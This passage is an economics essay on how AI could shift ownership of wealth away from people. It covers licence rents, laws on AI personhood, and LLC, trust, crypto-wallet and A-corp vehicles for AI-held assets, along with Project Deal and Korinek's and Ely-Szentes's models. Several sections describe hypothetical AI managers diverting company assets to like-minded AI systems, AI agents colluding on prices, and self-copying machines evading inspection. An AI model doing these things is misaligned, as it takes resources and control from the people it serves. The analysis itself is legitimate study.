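The two runs differ in more than the fee, so comparing them doesn't isolate the fee's effect. Wossnig runs a better test in the newer model, keeping automation the same while competition between AI companies drives the fee down. As the fee falls to zero, the foreign share drops from 69% towards zero. In Wossnig's framework, then, the fee causes the transfer abroad, and automation matters because it gives the owner of the AI model something large to charge for.

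That conclusion doesn't hold in every economy. In both runs, residents still earn wages, and they and their government use part of them to buy shares, but full automation would remove those wages. Returns on capital might also stay high instead of falling to zero, in which case whichever side reinvested more would own a growing share of the assets even without a fee.

Foreigners can also come to own more by paying for the new machines. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) considers this case for a small open economy, with Europe in mind. Suppose output is £100, with £60 going to wages and £40 to capital that residents own. Automation then raises output to £150, with £65 going to wages and £85 to capital. If foreigners financed all the added capital, the extra £45 of capital income goes abroad. Residents are left with £105, so they gain only £5 of the £50 increase, all of it through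 wages. The paper assumes that foreigners provide the money and doesn't explain why residents wouldn't. But it shows that a country can lose most of the gains from automation even when nobody charges a monopoly price.

### If the AI company spends its fees on goods

The 69% figure depends heavily on the rule that the AI company can buy only local assets. In a real economy, someone who receives pounds can spend them on British goods or assets, or swap them with somebody who will. Assets pass to foreigners only to the extent that Britain doesn't pay for its AI with extra exports.

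Wossnig tests this by varying the fraction of the fee that the company takes home as goods. Foreigners end up with about 70% of the capital if the company takes no goods, and none of the capital if it takes the whole fee as goods. In the second case, the country still has less capital than it would have had, because goods it could have invested go abroad each year, and output settles at 70% to 75% of what it would have been.

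Wossnig's central assumption is that the AI company takes home half of its licence fees. This is reasonable, since foreign investors in mature economies reinvest roughly 40% to 60% of their income, though licence fees are easier to take home than a factory's profits. In the model, the company doesn't choose this fraction, and there is no exchange rate. In reality, such large payments would probably weaken the currency. That would make both exports and assets cheaper for foreigners, and it is hard to say which they would buy more of.

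Residents of the simulated country also cannot buy shares in the AI company, though real residents often can. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported in mid-November that Anthropic would list on the Nasdaq exchange the following week, which would open it to British pension funds. If British residents owned a fifth of the company, a fifth of the fee would in effect come back to them, but they would have to buy the shares first. Wossnig values the right to collect the fee at about 2.2 years of national output. Buyers at that price would earn an ordinary return, and the earlier owners would keep the gain.

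### Whether the fee would survive competition

The model's results all depend on the AI company being able to charge well above its costs indefinitely. Wossnig acknowledges this, describing the rent as a bet on the future because the leading AI companies were losing money when the paper came out in June 2026.

The size of the fee affects how much property changes hands more than it affects the ranking of taxes. When Wossnig varies the fee from 10% to 40% of the value added in cognitive work, the levy always slows the purchases more than the robot tax does. If the owner's pricing power grows as AI spreads, the fee reaches about a quarter of output and the foreign share reaches 82%. If AI also takes over a growing part of the economy, the fee approaches half of output and foreigners own nearly everything.

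Wossnig calls the 13% figure a floor for this reason. That seems too strong, because competition cuts the fee to zero in the paper's own experiment. The labour share hardly changes in that experiment, because the money that used to leave as a fee goes partly to wages and partly to local owners of AI hardware. The government gets nothing from competition, since there is no longer a rent to tax.

The companies' accounts for 2026 don't yet show anything like the simulated rent. In the model, AI revenue is about 37% of output and the fee about 13%, so about a third of revenue is profit after every cost, including an ordinary return on the computers. Dina reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic did much better, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third,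 on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Excluding share-based pay and charges for a donation scheme, its margin was 15%, down from 19%.

The fees are also small next to a national economy. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's filing by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. If that fraction still held in the third quarter of 2026, its foreign customers together were paying about $23 billion a year. In the model, a country the size of Britain would pay something like $500 billion a year in rent alone.

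Losses don't prove that the companies earn no rent, because they spend enormous sums on developing their next models. If a company could stop this spending and keep its customers, much of its revenue would be rent, but if rivals would overtake it within a year, the spending is a permanent cost of staying in business. The evidence is mixed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. But it argues that customers who have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software pipelines and compliance procedures won't switch easily, even when a rival's model scores as well.

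### Cheap models and expensive ones

Some customers do switch. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about 87 cents from V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. That makes it hard for anybody to charge much more than the cost of the computing.

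Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, was spending more each month on AI than on its 25 employees. In June 2026 it switched its default model from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model and cut its AI costs by about 95%, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), a Chinese news report on American firms' use of cheap Chinese models. Larger customers also have some bargaining power. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

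Most spending on AI models still goes to the more expensive closed models. In early November, Chinese models handled 55% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Yet open models received 4% of what American businesses spent on AI models, according to a survey cited by 凤凰网. On the developer platform Vercel, open-weight models handled 29% of the text in June and received less than 4% of the spending, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026). On those figures, Vercel's customers paid roughly ten times as much for the same amount of text from a closed model.

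Customers evidently think the best models are worth a large premium for some tasks. The premium could last if the hardest work always needs the newest model, or it could disappear once cheap models are good enough for nearly everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese labs cut some prices by as much as 99% in six months, but that at least one charges as much as the American leaders.

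Total fees need not fall with prices if AI use grows enough. OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in a week a year earlier, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). But rent can grow with that volume only if the price stays above the cost of supply. So far the leading companies have shown that they can charge high prices, but not that they can keep much of the money.

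### Whether software or hardware earns the rent

Much of it goes to the suppliers of computing power. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost far more than capacity under long contracts. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

In Growiec and colleagues' framework, once AI software can do all essential tasks, the share of income that goes to physical capital, including computers and robots, rises towards 100% in the long run. This is because software can spread almost instantly to every available machine, which makes machines the scarce input. The share that goes to AI software may rise sharply for a time but eventually falls towards zero. In Wossnig's mature economy, by contrast, 13% of output goes to the AI model forever and none goes to the machines.

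The papers disagree because they assume different things are scarce. Wossnig assumes that anyone can build more machines but nobody can copy the leading model. Growiec and colleagues assume that software is plentiful and leave out monopoly pricing. The accounts for 2026 fit their view somewhat better, but a chip shortage can end within a few years, and Growiec and colleagues also suggest that AI companies are deliberately charging low prices in order to grow. If most of the income does go to hardware owners, foreign owners of chips and data centres could still use it to buy up a country's assets. The country could protect itself by owning some of the chips and data centres.

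### Replacing the foreign owner with an AI system

Growiec and colleagues noted that foreign owners and autonomous AI are equivalent for local inequality, so Wossnig's simulation also describes an AI that owns property, charges people a fee and buys their capital with the proceeds. The simulation may fit an AI system better than a foreign company. Human shareholders eventually spend some of the fee on things like cars and holidays. An AI system might have no use for these and put the whole fee into assets, as the buyer in the basic model does. Anything it did consume would slow its purchases.

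The two cases are equivalent only within Britain. Humanity's share of the world's wealth falls if an AI system buys Britain's capital, but not if American shareholders buy it.

In Wossnig's model, the fee goes to whoever owns the rights to the AI model. To receive it, the AI system that does the insurer's claims work would also have to own those rights or control a company that owns them.

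## How AI systems could acquire and keep assets

Under current US law, an AI system cannot own anything in its own name. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) states that AI systems are not legal persons, meaning entities that can have rights and duties of their own. No country appears to let an AI system hold title to property. But companies are legal persons, and the rules on what may run a company have large gaps.

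### Laws that bar or allow AI ownership

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, and four of those states have enacted them. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when the public argument was mostly about animal rights and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Tennessee's law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

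These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no property rights. They mainly stop judges from creating such rights. AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. A company in Idaho can own a warehouse whether its manager is a human or a program. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Oklahoma bill expressly does not change the status of existing corporations.

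Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. The Ohio bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Even if these bills became law, a human director could approve whatever an AI system recommended.

Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents could run and which could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. BusinessDay notes that the company, not the AI, would receive legal recognition. The draft also required more people than the government had suggested. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations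 at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied.

President Javier Milei defended the plan in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), partly by arguing that legal personality gives a business its own net worth, against which anyone it cheats can make a claim. This is a reasonable point about liability, but a company with its own net worth and no shareholders could also accumulate property that no human owned.

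On 20 August, with the bill still in a Senate committee, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had changed its position and would require a responsible human or legal person. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said the board would need at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so under that wording the responsible human might be in that second company instead.

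### Companies, trusts and wallets

In other countries, an AI system would have to use existing legal forms. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an AI system can run the business only as long as those people let it. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because its owners can write almost any system of management into their agreement. *How to Count AIs* cites the law professors Lynn LoPucki, who argued in 2018 that autonomous software could operate through ordinary business entities, and Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2019 that a program could control such an entity through private agreements.

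In Bayern's best-known version, a person founds an LLC, signs an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns, leaving it with no members. It is unclear whether courts would accept this, and many states dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members.

If somebody used an LLC to hold assets for an AI system, the authorities might not find out. Wyoming requires a new LLC to provide only its name and the details of its registered agent, a local contact for legal papers. The federal government exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting who ultimately owns them.

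In a trust, the trustee holds legal title to property but must use it as the trust deed directs. An AI system can't be a trustee because it isn't a legal person. However, some US states, including Delaware, allow trusts that serve a purpose and have no human beneficiary. A donor could set one up to pay for an AI system's computing, and the trustee, a person or a trust company, would have to make the payments.

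Cryptocurrency comes closest to letting AI systems hold assets without human involvement. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that software can generate a key for itself, whereas a bank asks for a passport or company papers. One AI agent could then hire another by putting money into a smart contract, a program that releases the payment once the work passes a check. Card processors charge at least $0.30 per payment, so charging $0.001 for one query to a model is impractical. Xu expects blockchain networks to handle payments that small.

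*The Agent Economy* is a design, though, and doesn't show that such agents would make money. A key gives an agent control of assets but no title that a court would enforce on its behalf, so the agent can't sue a thief who copies the key. A legal person would have to hold any land or conventionally registered shares for it. Unless the agent runs on tamper-resistant chips, as Xu proposes, whoever operates its computer may also be able to read the key.

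### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it, and any change of owner would take effect only once it was on a public record, as with land.

The human owner would give a private key to an AI manager. The manager could use the key to spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One system might be able to inspect a home network but not change it, while another could buy things for up to $100. A bank that received a payment order would check that the signature was valid and the order was within the limit, but it wouldn't need to know which copy of which model had sent the order.

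The proposal is mainly about liability. If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take the damages out of its assets, and its owners would normally lose no more than their stake. The threat of losing assets is supposed to deter AI systems from causing harm, because they need resources, above all computing, to achieve anything. For the same reason, AI managers would share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems would eventually run out of money for computing. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the surviving A-corps would have coherent goals that generally match those of their senior AI managers.

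An A-corp that pursues its managers' goals is close to being an AI that holds property, even though a person legally owns it. Competition might make this worse for human owners, since an A-corp that reinvests all its profits will outgrow one that pays its owner a dividend.

### Owning a company without controlling it

Whether an AI-run company still counts as human wealth depends on whether its owners can dismiss the AI manager and take money out. Suppose a woman owns all the shares in a company with $10 million of assets, and an AI manager reinvests the returns. If she can replace the manager and withdraw the money whenever she likes, the $10 million is hers in practice, even if she never looks at the accounts.

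If the owner can't withdraw anything for 20 years, she may not have lost anything. The company will be worth about $67 million by then, and a buyer who wants a 10% return a year would pay $10 million for it today. But if there is a 5% chance each year that the owner permanently loses the power to withdraw, today's value drops to about $3.6 million. If no owner can ever replace the manager or receive a payment, the shares are worthless, even though the register still lists a human owner.

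Wealth statistics generally count property by its legal owner, so they could show people owning the whole economy even if those people could no longer spend most of what they owned.

An AI manager could also use its control to transfer assets out of the company, for example by overpaying for services from a second company run by an AI system with the same goals. In an ordinary company, the owners can sometimes escape a contract by showing that an employee had no authority to sign it. An A-corp couldn't use this defence against a contract signed by one of its AI systems, because the law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. Rules against conflicts of interest might still help the owners, but courts would have to decide how those rules apply when both managers are AI systems.

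### Where the first assets could come from

An AI system that controls a company still needs assets to put in it. Founders must pay in part of a company's capital at the start, and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista asked whether an AI could have funds of its own for this or whether a human would always have to supply them.

The simplest way for an AI system to acquire assets is to receive them as gifts. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Strangers later sent it cryptocurrency tokens worth over $1 million on paper. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, remained in charge of the money, so the chatbot's ownership was more nominal than legal.

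A loan is harder to get because a new agent has no collateral. Xu suggests that agents could borrow against their reputation, which would suffer if they didn't repay. This works only if the reputation is worth more to the agent than the loan. An agent that can create a new identity in seconds may prefer to keep the money and start again.

Trading also requires an initial stake, and profits take time to add up. An agent that started with $1,000 would need about 53 years to reach $1 billion if it earned 30% a year, or 20 years if it earned 100%. Such returns get harder to earn as the sums grow, because a large buyer pushes prices up.

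*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) mentions a proposed test in which an AI agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do this repeatedly would soon be rich if it were allowed to keep the money. But its copies could do it too, and they would all be competing for the same customers.

### Why copying should hold down AI wages

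As Davidson argued, the same problem applies to an AI system that tries to save out of wages. Suppose an AI accountant rents a computer for $2 an hour and does work worth $50 an hour to a client. If it is the only one, it can charge almost $50 and save almost $48. But if copies of it compete for the work, it saves nothing. If there are enough computers for all the copies, they undercut each other until the price falls towards the $2 rent, and the $48 goes to clients. If there aren't, the owners of the computers can raise the rent until the $48 goes to them.

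The economist Robin Hanson developed this argument for a different kind of machine worker, first in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and later in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines software copies of human brains, or "ems", that can do any job a person can do. Their wages fall to roughly the cost of running them. This would happen even if most ems refused to copy themselves for such low pay, because the few who agreed could fill every vacancy with their own copies.

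This is the strongest objection to Millidge's leak, in which AI systems keep part of what they earn by working on rented computers. Training costs don't change the result much. If the AI accountant cost $1 million to train and a thousand copies each work 2,000 hours, recovering that cost adds $0.50 an hour to the price. That money goes to whoever paid for the training, so the accountant still has nothing to save.

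### When copies could earn more than they cost

Hanson's argument requires that copying is cheap and legal, and that someone is free to do it. An AI system that controlled its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could refuse to let others run them. It could then charge a monopoly price, as the foreign company does in Wossnig's simulation. Until rivals trained an equally good model, the system could save the extra income. A law that limited copying would also raise AI wages.

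What an AI system learns on the job could also protect its income. A fresh copy of the accountant's model wouldn't have ten years of a client's records or the client's trust. This advantage helps the AI system only if it controls those records. If its owner can copy them, the owner can give them to another copy of the model and put it to work at cost.

Copies might also avoid undercutting each other. Hadfield and Koh survey experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Real-world evidence of this also comes from German petrol stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017.

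AI agents may also be able to read each other's code, whereas people can't read each other's intentions. Suppose two AI accountants run the same program, which charges $50 if the other's program is identical and $2 if it isn't. If one switches to a program that charges $49, the other charges $2 and gets all the work. Neither gains by switching, so both keep charging $50, even if they compete only once. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

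However, collusion is an unreliable source of AI wealth. It could delay the fall in AI wages, but probably not for long in a business that is easy to enter, because a third accountant that charged $10 would take the other two's clients. Competition law also forbids companies from agreeing on prices.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which AI systems take over the economy without earning wages or owning anything. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all production goes into making machines, and people get nothing to consume.

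Even a small difference in copying rates is enough for mutant machines to become common. If one machine in a million is a mutant, and the number of mutants grows 5% faster than the number of ordinary machines in each generation, mutants make up half of all machines after about 283 generations. The result is extreme because nobody in the model can reliably detect the fault. If buyers could test the machines well enough, they would stop buying the mutants, so the model is better evidence for the value of inspection than for any particular forecast.

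### When stronger AI agents bargain with weaker ones

The copying argument assumes that AI systems of equal ability compete with each other. An AI system that bargains better than everyone else could still make money, and a few experiments have measured that advantage.

The most realistic example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the run that employees honoured by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

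Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants didn't know which model they had.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
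|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, but close |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price was about $20, so the price gaps were 12% to 13%. Some were much larger. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic warns that the estimates might be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at choosing whom to trade with.

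People with the weaker agent gave little sign of noticing. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger agent rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but such a small group is weak evidence that people couldn't tell. Even if 60% of people truly preferred Opus, a test on 28 of them would detect it only about one time in seven.

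Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic notes that instructions did matter in Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), so this result may not hold in other markets.

Hadfield and Koh describe how the instructions people give AI agents could leave everyone worse off. People usually benefit from sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are, and they can design an AI agent to hold out for as much as they like. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bike and a buyer would pay $80. If the seller's agent rejects anything below $75 and the buyer's agent rejects anything above $45, there is no sale, and the two people lose $40 of value between them. Hadfield and Koh also cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found "large disparities"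 in the deals that different AI agents could get.

### AI agents running a shop

AI agents were at first bad at running a business, which takes more than bargaining. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees talk it into discounts. Newer models with better tools mostly stopped the losses later that year.

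Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with about $1,500. Both models are now old, so the gap between them is more informative than the sums. In a real market, competitors would copy a successful vending machine, so the simulation is a limited guide to real profits.

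### Whether the gaps would add up

Participants in Project Deal made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each in the run that counted. By Anthropic's estimates, using Haiku for all of these trades would have cost a participant about $14. A loss like that shifts ownership only if it happens repeatedly and the winner reinvests the gains.

If two people with weak AI agents would trade a second-hand item for $20, a dealer with a strong agent could buy it from one for $17.55 and sell it to the other for $22.68, a 29% profit. Ten such trades, with all proceeds reinvested, would turn $100 into about $1,300. But if everyone had a strong agent, the dealer would buy and sell at about $20.23 and make nothing. The profit depends entirely on other people having weak agents, and other dealers with strong agents would soon compete for it.

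Weak agents might remain common if people don't realise what they are losing. A better model is worth using if it adds less than $2.45 to the cost of each purchase, and upgrading costs little compared with the loss. Consumer groups could test agents and publish the results, as they do for cars. I expect most people would switch once they knew, unless the best models were unavailable to them. The gap would then last only until cheaper models caught up.

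How long the gap lasts also depends on what people are buying. Nearly everything in Project Deal was one of a kind, so each price was open to negotiation. A supermarket charges every customer the same, and even a weak agent can find the cheapest shop for a standard product. Gaps should last longest where every deal is different and prices are private, as with houses, salaries and company takeovers. A 12% gap on a median-priced American house would be about $50,000, but no experiment has shown that the gap stays at 12% when so much money is at stake.

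In Project Deal, the profits went to the people the agents worked for, so the gaps are evidence about inequality among people. Those gaps would shift property to AI systems only if the agents could keep what they gained. In the closest case, an employee called Mikaela told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf, but legally they belong to Mikaela or the company.

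## When a smaller share becomes a loss in absolute terms

A retired couple can live well for thirty years without earning a wage because the law protects their savings and shops accept their money. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that people in general could similarly keep a high standard of living through dividends, welfare payments and charity, even if nobody could survive on a wage. Their share of all wealth might shrink to almost nothing without anyone taking their property.

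Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Investment can't create more land, so as AI workers multiply, each worker, human or AI, has less land to work with. Better technology can make up for this for a long time, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When only people work, wages have a floor because starving workers leave the labour force. Once AI can do every job, the floor is the cost of running an AI system, which could be much lower.

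Barnett has also argued that a peaceful decline in humanity's share need not be bad. The new wealth of the Industrial Revolution mostly didn't come at the aristocrats' expense, and many of them lived better as their class lost power. AI systems may also have interests that count morally. Most people are glad when children grow up and lawfully acquire property, and Barnett sees no reason to treat a sufficiently sophisticated AI differently just because it isn't biological.

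Kulveit and colleagues would call the same future "an enormous loss of human potential", even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen.

The two sides use different baselines. If people go from owning $90 of a $100 world to owning $200 of a $2,000 world, Barnett compares the $200 with the $90, while Kulveit and colleagues compare it with what $2,000 could have done for people. Whether the other $1,800 is a loss depends on what the AI systems do with it. It is wasted if they spend it on calculations that matter to nobody, but if they have worthwhile experiences and projects of their own, the world as a whole could gain even though humanity loses. No economic model can settle which of these is true. But both sides would agree that it's bad if people can't afford to eat, and whether they can depends on prices.

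### A landowner and a tenant

Suppose two households each receive $40,000 a year in dividends. They spend most of it, so their dividends grow by only 2% a year. The economy grows by 6%, and land rents grow with it. One household rents its home and pays $10,000 a year for the land under it. The other owns an identical plot.

| Year | Dividends of each household | Land rent | Tenant has left | Landowner has left |
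|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $48,800 | $17,900 | $30,900 | $48,800 |
| 20 | $59,400 | $32,100 | $27,400 | $59,400 |
| 30 | $72,500 | $57,400 | $15,000 | $72,500 |
| 36 | $81,600 | $81,500 | $100 | $81,600 |

After 36 years, each household's dividends have shrunk by three quarters relative to the whole economy. The landowner can still spend twice as much as before, but the tenant can pay only for the land. For the first eight years, though, the tenant has slightly more to spend each year.

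The landowner did start out richer, by the value of the plot. But a tenant with the same amount in a fund that held land could have paid the rising rent from the fund's rising income. This tenant was ruined because the rent rose faster than the value of anything the household owned.

### People and machines on the same land

Anton Korinek, who later wrote the wage model with Suh, studied this kind of competition in talks he gave in 2018 and 2019. He treats people and machines alike, whereas economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. A person uses food, a machine uses electricity and repairs, and both supply work. Each group grows if its members get more than they need for upkeep and shrinks if they get less.

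Output also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, uses this formula for an economy in which machines can replace people completely:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to landowners.

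Suppose α is one half and output is 10 times the square root of the total work done. Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units.

Now add a machine that does as much work as one person and also needs one unit of upkeep. Output rises by about half a unit, so the machine costs more than it adds and people have less. A machine that does the work of four people adds about two units and uses one, which leaves people better off. The break-even point is a machine that does the work of two. In general, with s_h and s_m for the upkeep of a person and a machine, machines help people if

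(1 − α) A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

Weak machines are therefore the ones that crowd people out from the start. This is less worrying because nobody seeking a profit would build a machine that couldn't cover its own upkeep. With strong machines, the outcome depends on who owns the land. Korinek calls the set of possible steady states a frontier, and the table shows some points on it for machines that do the work of four people.

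| Who owns the land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines in existence | 100 | 0 |
| People | 133 | 67 |
| Half people, half machines | 93 | 218 |
| A quarter people, three quarters machines | 52 | 305 |
| Machines | 0 | 400 |

In the second row, each person earns a wage of 0.25, a quarter of what it takes to live, and gets the other 0.75 from land rent. This is Barnett's world of retirees, with wages far below subsistence and more people than before. The machines earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek notes that they could be described as either human property or "emancipated but broke". Davidson's argument about copying implies that AI workers would end up in the same position.

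People lose something with every plot that passes to machines, but they stay better off than they would have been without machines until their share of the land falls to about 55%. Below that, they suffer an absolute loss even by Barnett's baseline. The model's population rises and falls with the resources available. This no longer describes rich countries, so that column is better read as a rough measure of total human consumption.

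The last row describes an economy in which machines produce only for other machines. Korinek uses this case to reject the common idea that an economy needs people as customers.

### How the land would change hands

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek lists ways machines could gain resources within property law: they might start with some assets, be more productive, or be more patient. Other ways, such as brute force and computer viruses, fall outside property law.

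Patient buyers will pay more for land because they accept a lower return. Suppose a plot earns $100 a year in rent and nobody expects the rent to change. A buyer who is content with a return of 2% will pay up to $5,000 for it. An owner who wants 4% values it at $2,500 and will gladly sell for $4,000. The owner is richer on the day of the sale, but if the family then spends the money on living expenses, they end up as tenants. An AI system productive enough to earn more than its upkeep has money left over each year to buy land.

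Korinek's most pessimistic result assumes that machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and human numbers then fall towards zero unless at least one of three things is true:

- AI systems have no property rights, so people stay at the best point for them on the frontier.
- AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods.
- AI systems need something that only human labour can help to make.

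The first condition seems stricter than necessary. If the machines in the example improve until each does the work of 16 people, and people keep half the land, that half supports 315 people instead of 93, because better machines raise the rent on whatever people still own. In this simple case, people die out only if they keep losing land, so protecting part of their land would be enough to prevent this.

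*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who warned in 1983 that human labour could lose its importance as horses had when tractors arrived. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Their work had lost its value and they owned no land to live on, so the comparison fits a tenant with no savings much better than it fits a landowner.

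Korinek also tries to measure how much of the American economy machines already absorb, and gets 18% of spending in 2018, compared with 68% for people. But the 18% is investment, which includes new houses, and people own nearly all of what it pays for, so it is a poor measure of competition between people and machines.

### Machines that use electricity to copy themselves

In the cases discussed so far, people were safe as long as they kept their property. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own everything and still end up with nothing to consume. This is the "mutant" machine model that Hadfield and Koh summarise.

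The supply of electricity is fixed. People own all of it and all the firms, and the firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. Each machine's software sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making goods for people. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more copies.

If buyers can read the machines' software, machines that copy themselves too much sell for nothing, so firms give them little electricity and they die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faster copiers get as much electricity as the rest and spread.

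In the surprising intermediate case, buyers have a good but imperfect measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies either way, with small errors more common than large ones, and buyers destroy all of a machine's copies if its reading is higher than an efficient machine could produce. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is caught 12.5% of the time, so an average of 0.92 copies survive and it dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is caught only 0.5% of the time, so an average of about 1.005 copies survive and it spreads.

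However accurate the measure is, a small enough excess can escape it, because as the excess shrinks, the chance of detection falls much faster than the advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, all the electricity goes into making machines. People still own every firm and power station, and therefore 100% of the wealth, but that wealth buys nothing because the price of both electricity and machines is zero.

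The proof relies on the measurement errors tailing off smoothly. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, an average of only 0.96 copies would survive, and it would die out. Buyers in the model also judge a machine only by the record of the machine that made it. A real buyer could pool the records of thousands of machines running the same software and quite easily spot a 1% excess. The model is more useful as a warning that ownership is worth only what the property produces for its owner.

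### Two economies on one planet

In the scenario where AI systems accumulate capital but respect human property, Growiec and colleagues expect the AI economy to grow quickly and become increasingly self-contained. The human economy stays roughly as it was, and none of the extra growth reaches people.

If the two economies used entirely different resources, people could keep living much as they do now. This would satisfy Korinek's second condition and resembles the zone without AI that Restrepo uses to argue that total wages can't fall. But Growiec and colleagues point out that on a finite planet the two might conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy operated entirely in space.

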